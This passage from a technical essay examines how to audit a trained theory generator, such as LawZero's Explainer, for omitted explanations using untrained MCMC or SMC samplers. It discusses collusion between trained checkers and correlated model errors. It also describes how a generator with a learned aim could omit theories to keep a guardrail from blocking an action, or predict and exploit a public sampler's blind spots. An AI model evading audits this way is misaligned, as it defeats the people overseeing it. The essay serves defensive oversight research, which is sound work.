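Replacing L_max with the likelihoods found so far gives a much smaller number, but not a valid bound. Albert's runs used a stopping rule of this kind, which multiplied the remaining share of the prior by the likelihood the run had reached. The narrow mode's peak likelihood was 100,000 times the wide mode's, so a run that had found only the wide mode could greatly underestimate what remained.

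A confirmed omission doesn't depend on these bounds or on whether the chain mixed. How much a run that finds no omission tells us depends on the detection rate d, the sampler's chance of finding an omission if there is one. Suppose an engineer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the generator omits an important theory on some dataset. If d is 0.9 and the sampler finds no omission, that chance falls to about 9%. If the omitted theory would lie far from the others and d is only 0.1, the chance falls only to about 47%.

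## What an untrained sampler shares with the generator and what it does not

A detection rate of 0.1 is poor, and a second trained network might do better on theories that lie far apart. The reason to use an untrained sampler anyway is the risk of collusion, which here means that a checker overlooks the same omissions as the system it checks, even without a plan or any communication.

### The collusion argument

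The argument runs as follows:

1. A generator can leave out a theory because its training data or method made the theory hard to learn. It could also have learned an aim that the omission serves, such as keeping a guardrail from blocking an action.
2. A second network with similar data or a similar objective can acquire the same gaps or the same aim.
3. A fixed sampling algorithm has no fitted parameters in which an aim could form. Its proposal rule, the scores and a stream of random numbers determine every move.
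4. Its errors therefore depend on the shape of the posterior, the moves, the length of the run and chance. They don't depend on what would happen if nobody noticed the omission.

Engineers can also read the sampler's code, which they can't do with the weights of a large network. They can repeat a run with the same seed to confirm its output, and with new seeds to see how much of the result was luck.

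Studies of language models support the claim that trained systems tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard dataset, models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size. After allowing for these factors, more accurate models still had more correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds the same trend with a measure that discounts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and switching to a different architecture may not be enough to prevent it.

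*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, and the paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause. These figures probably overstate the shared bias, because both models' errors on a question depend on the same unpredictable outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no training.

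All three studies concern wrong answers, so they apply to missing theories only by analogy. The three GFlowNets independently missed the same distant ring, which is more direct evidence, although from a toy problem.

### Omissions that need no cooperation

For any given theory, the sampler's random numbers are independent of the generator's training. Across theories, their failures can still be correlated, because the same theories may be hard for both. For example, a good theory surrounded by poor ones is hard to find both for a GFlowNet, which learns only from the routes it tries, and for a Markov chain that makes small edits.

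Suppose there are 100 important theories, and the sampler finds each of 80 with probability 0.9 and each of the other 20 with probability 0.1. If the generator omits ten of the 100 at random, the sampler finds 7.4 of those ten on average. If all ten come from the 20 it rarely finds, it finds one on average. The sampler is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from which theories the generator omits.

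The generator and the sampler can miss the same theories because those theories are hard for both to reach. Repeated audits can also cause this overlap, because retraining on the omissions the sampler finds leaves the ones it doesn't. A generator with a learned aim could also cause it deliberately. MCMC and SMC are public algorithms, so a capable network might predict which theories they rarely reach and leave out only those.

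Engineers can make this harder by choosing the sampler's moves after fixing the generator's weights. They can also rewrite the theories in a second language, because the distance between two theories depends on the language. In the earlier example of two theories that differ in eight parts, a chain that changed one part at a time needed at least 2.2 billion steps. The theories are one edit apart in a language where a single symbol sets all eight parts, but somebody has to think of including that symbol.

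### The shared prior, language and likelihood

The sampler has to use the same definition of a good theory as the generator, or the comparison would be meaningless. It may share other things merely for convenience.

| Shared element | What the audit can miss | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Theory language | Theories the language can't express | Repeat the audit in another language |
| Prior | Theories the prior makes too improbable | Rescore the sampler's theories under other priors |
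| Likelihood | Theories whose fit to the data it underrates | Recompute likelihoods by an independent method |
| Starting points taken from the generator | Theories far from its proposals | Start from the prior or from published theories |
| Settings tuned on the generator's proposals | Modes where those settings work badly | Tune on theories from other sources |
| Choice of instances | Omissions on other kinds of data | Choose real cases at random after training |

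The generator and the sampler use the same theory language, so comparing them can't reveal explanations that the language can't express. If the language allows only causal graphs without loops, neither can propose that two variables cause each other. The two can then agree, with a missing mass of zero, even when the true explanation is a feedback loop.

In LawZero's 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues formally require that the class of causal models their system considers include at least one correct model. They find this plausible because the class covers natural language, mathematics and code of unrestricted length. However, the Predictor answers only queries of bounded length, so a sampler that gets its scores from the Predictor has the same limit.

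A prior that favours brevity also favours known theories. Bengio explains that a known theory can be very short because it can cite a paper or an encyclopedia entry, while a new one has to be spelled out. A reference to one of a billion documents takes about 30 bits. A new theory that takes 130 bits has about 10^−30 times the prior probability of the known one, so it must make the data 10^30 times as likely to reach the same posterior probability. If the data are weaker than that, a generator that leaves out the new theory is reproducing the posterior correctly, and comparing it with the sampler gives no reason to count the omission as an error.

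An error in the likelihood has a similar effect. In the six-theory example, if the software makes B's likelihood 1,000 times too low, B's score falls from 25 to 0.025 and its share of the posterior falls to about 0.03%. A perfect sampler would then almost never visit B, so the generator that never proposes B would pass the audit.

### Trained proposals

A trained network can also propose candidates to an otherwise untrained sampler. The Metropolis-Hastings acceptance step corrects for the network's bias toward some theories, as long as the chain can reach every theory with a positive score and the engineer computes the ratio of proposal probabilities correctly.

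Several recent methods use language models in this way. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) picks a random position in a text, has a model rewrite everything after it, and then accepts or rejects the result. The paper notes that any language model with any sampling strategy can make the proposals, as long as the chain is irreducible and aperiodic. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) makes the same point about texts that must follow a formal grammar.

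*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) notes that rewriting only the end of a text limits how quickly the chain can explore, because each new text keeps everything before the chosen position. The ratio in its acceptance rule is simplest when the base model makes the proposals.

*BayesPrompt* (2026) shows how to compute proposal probabilities with two proposal models. One predicts a token from the text before it, and the other from the text after it and the answer the prompt should produce. The proposal probability is the chance of choosing the position times the chosen model's probability for the new token. However, the second model is a fine-tuned version of the first, so the two may share blind spots.

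These guarantees hold only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Suppose an auditor uses the generator as the proposer for the six theories. If it never proposes B, the chain can't reach B and settles on the other five. If it proposes B once in a million draws, the chain takes about a million steps to reach B and then stays there for about 333,000 steps. B's long-run share is the correct 25%, but a run of 10,000 steps has only a 1% chance of visiting B.

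Settings that look harmless can make this worse. For example, lowering a language model's temperature shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. If the only two options have probabilities of 99% and 1%, a temperature of 0.25 reduces the 1% to about one in a hundred million.

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler mistake. Its system predicts an outcome, such as whether a patient will return to hospital, from a few yes-or-no questions that a language model suggests. If the model suggests questions without using any data, most are irrelevant and the chain moves slowly. If it uses all the data, the mistake is to assume that its suggestions are draws from the posterior. Under that assumption, the proposal ratio exactly cancels the score ratio, so the chain accepts every proposal. An auditor who assumed this about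 a theory generator would get the generator's own output back.

Feng and colleagues instead split the data at random. The model makes suggestions from one part, and the other part determines whether the chain accepts them. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the chain's long-run distribution concentrates on the best sets of questions as the data grow, even if the model's suggestions don't match any consistent prior. But under any acceptance rule, the chain can add only questions that the model suggests.

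Engineers can limit the influence of a trained proposer by mixing in an untrained one:

Q_mix(T′ | T) = (1 − ε) × Q_trained(T′ | T) + ε × Q_untrained(T′ | T)

They draw candidates from Q_mix and use it in the acceptance ratio. The flow of probability between any two theories is then at least ε times what it would be with the untrained proposal alone, whatever the network has learned. The same lower bound holds for the conductance of every group of theories and for the spectral gap. With ε = 0.1, the trained proposer can therefore slow the chain, as measured by the gap, by at most a factor of about ten. If the untrained rule picks one of the other five theories at random, the mixed chain reaches B in about 50 steps instead of a million.

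The untrained proposal limits the guarantee. If the untrained chain would need 62.5 million steps to cross a bottleneck, the mixture guarantees a crossing only within about 625 million. The trained part may make the crossing much faster, but this isn't guaranteed.

Using a trained network as the prior departs further from an untrained sampler than using one as the proposer. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses a language model for both. The algorithm tries to recover a hidden program from examples of its behaviour, and chooses which inputs to query next. It groups programs that behave identically on a set of test inputs. On the CodeARC benchmark, it was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than an agent that used the language model alone.

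Importance weights correct for the model's proposals but not for its prior. Chan and Cotterell prove that the exact version of the algorithm gives a wrong result if and only if some group with a higher prior probability than the correct one also fits every answer received. They also found that the model's miscalibrated prior limited accuracy in practice. A trained prior changes which theories an audit treats as probable, whereas a trained proposer can make the audit slower.

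### Theories in plain English

Random edits work badly on English sentences. If an edit replaces three words with random words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of getting a particular three-word replacement is about one in 10^14. Most samplers for theories in plain English therefore rely on a language model.

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* uses the same model at every stage, to write the ten starting hypotheses, suggest revisions and make the predictions that determine each hypothesis's likelihood. The method accepts revisions on the likelihood ratio alone because it treats the model as a black box and can't compute the probability that the model would write a given hypothesis.

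The acceptance step was still useful. On a task that required discovering that a label depends on whether the sum of four numbers is even, accepting every revision reduced accuracy from 97.2% to 75.0%. The SMC-based version reached 100% with all three random seeds, and its ten hypotheses agreed on every test case. They were correct here, but ten hypotheses from one model could also agree because the model never generated the alternative.

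An auditor can build an untrained sampler by filling templates such as "X causes Y" or "X happens only if Y" with terms from the data. This sampler covers a much smaller part of the language, but the generator's training does not influence which part.

### A sampler in LawZero's design

Bengio and colleagues call LawZero's Explainer a device for computational efficiency and not an independent source of truth, because the Predictor supplies the probability of everything the Explainer suggests. One fixed rule limits omissions by requiring the Explainer to suggest "X is true" whenever a query involves someone claiming X. The rule doesn't cover explanations that nobody has stated.

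An engineer could run an untrained sampler over statements and score them with the Predictor. Suppose a pump overheats and the Explainer suggests a worn bearing. The Predictor gives the worn bearing a prior probability of 0.3 and gives overheating a probability of 0.5 if the bearing is worn, so the score is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the sampler finds "the coolant valve is stuck", with a score of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, the Explainer has missed a higher-scoring explanation.

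But if the Predictor wrongly gives a stuck valve a prior probability of 0.001, that explanation scores 0.0009 and the sampler will miss it too. The audit compares the Explainer only with the Predictor, so someone would have to test the Predictor's probabilities separately, against outcomes or exact calculations.

The safety theorem in the same paper doesn't fill this gap. It concerns the Predictor's answers, including those averaged over the Explainer's suggestions, and gives no separate limit on what the Explainer leaves out. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold, compared with never answering. The theorem groups possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss and proves that

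probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C limits how much training can increase that fraction. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because a dangerous Predictor needs many coordinated errors and training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly.

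They give the same answer to the worry that training might create a hidden optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues its own goal. To cause serious harm, the optimiser would have to either show up in the explanations or keep many safety judgments wrong in a coordinated way. They concede that some of a network's internal beliefs may be impossible to express as statements. A sampler that searches over statements couldn't find those either.

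The paper illustrates how rare coordinated errors might be with a mental-health chatbot that can do severe harm only if the Predictor misjudges 10,000 separate turns of conversation. If 1% of Predictors made each error independently, the fraction making all of them would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and a missing explanation could make them dependent. If the Explainer never suggests that the chatbot is gradually isolating its users, all 10,000 estimates of harm could be too low for the same reason. The paper also excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, which would include many ordinary omissions.

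### How coherent current models are

Scores from a Predictor are most useful if its probabilities are consistent with each other. *Latent Coherence*, dated October 2026, tested this consistency in seven language models that had no Scientist AI training. For each item, a model receives some records and estimates the probability of an event X, the probability of each state of a hidden factor z, and the probability of X given each state, each in a separate call. By the law of total probability, the direct estimate for X should equal the average of the estimates for X given each state, weighted by the probability of that state.

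In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and z is whether one of them, a gazette, is careful. The correct probability that the gazette is careful is 0.258, and the correct probability that the plant closes is 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it isn't. The weighted average is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which is also the correct direct answer.

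The comparison covered 95 items and 1,590 prompts per model. The items involved unreliable sources, fault diagnosis, causal tables and claims with several parts, and all had exact correct answers. The table gives the gap between each model's direct answer and its own average, in log-odds. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. Some questions appeared in three wordings to separate random variation from persistent inconsistency.

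| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Direct answer's error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.73 | 4,400 |
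| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap is a root-mean-square over fewer items, so a few large inconsistencies can push it above the average gap, as they did for DeepSeek. Reasoning for longer about the same question did not detectably change coherence.

The models did almost perfectly when a synthetic item stated every number. They did worst on claims that had several parts and only verbal evidence, where the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Theories in natural language are likely to resemble these harder items. A sampler multiplies probabilities to get its scores, so errors can also build up. If ten probabilities in a theory were each too high by a factor of 1.3, its score would be too high by a factor of about 14.

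Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when two answers disagree, at least one must be wrong. An auditor could still use the gap to flag unreliable scores without knowing the correct answer, but the gap doesn't show which answer to trust. When it exceeded 0.5, the average was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini and 28% for Haiku.

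The persistent gaps come from only 83 comparisons per model, so their intervals are wide. The study also chose z and told the models what to consider, so it didn't test whether a model would propose the right hidden factor on its own.

### The case for trained auditors

Bengio argues for training a generator because a network can generalise to theories it was not trained on, and the same argument applies to an auditor. Deleu's tests on five-variable causal graphs support this argument, since the GFlowNet was far more accurate than either Markov chain.

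Engineers could train an auditor to look for theories that score high but have a low probability under the generator. GFlowNets have learned to divide a grid among themselves, which suggests that a network can be trained to search where another doesn't. Bengio proposes a related search, in which a system learns to find plausible theories that predict harm from a proposed action. Bengio argues that if the system searches well enough and finds no such theory, that should give us confidence that none exists.

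The collusion argument weakens that last inference, because the auditor's training may have left the same gap. If the auditor does find a theory, the argument doesn't weaken that evidence, because an engineer can confirm the theory in the same way as one found by MCMC or SMC.

Using both kinds of auditor therefore makes sense. If a trained one finds 60% of omissions and an untrained one finds 30%, together they find between 60% and 90%, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

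Planted omissions are an especially poor way to measure the share of missing theories that a trained auditor finds, because a second network with similar training will probably propose the deleted theories too. Published theories are a fairer test, but only if engineers kept them out of the auditor's training data.
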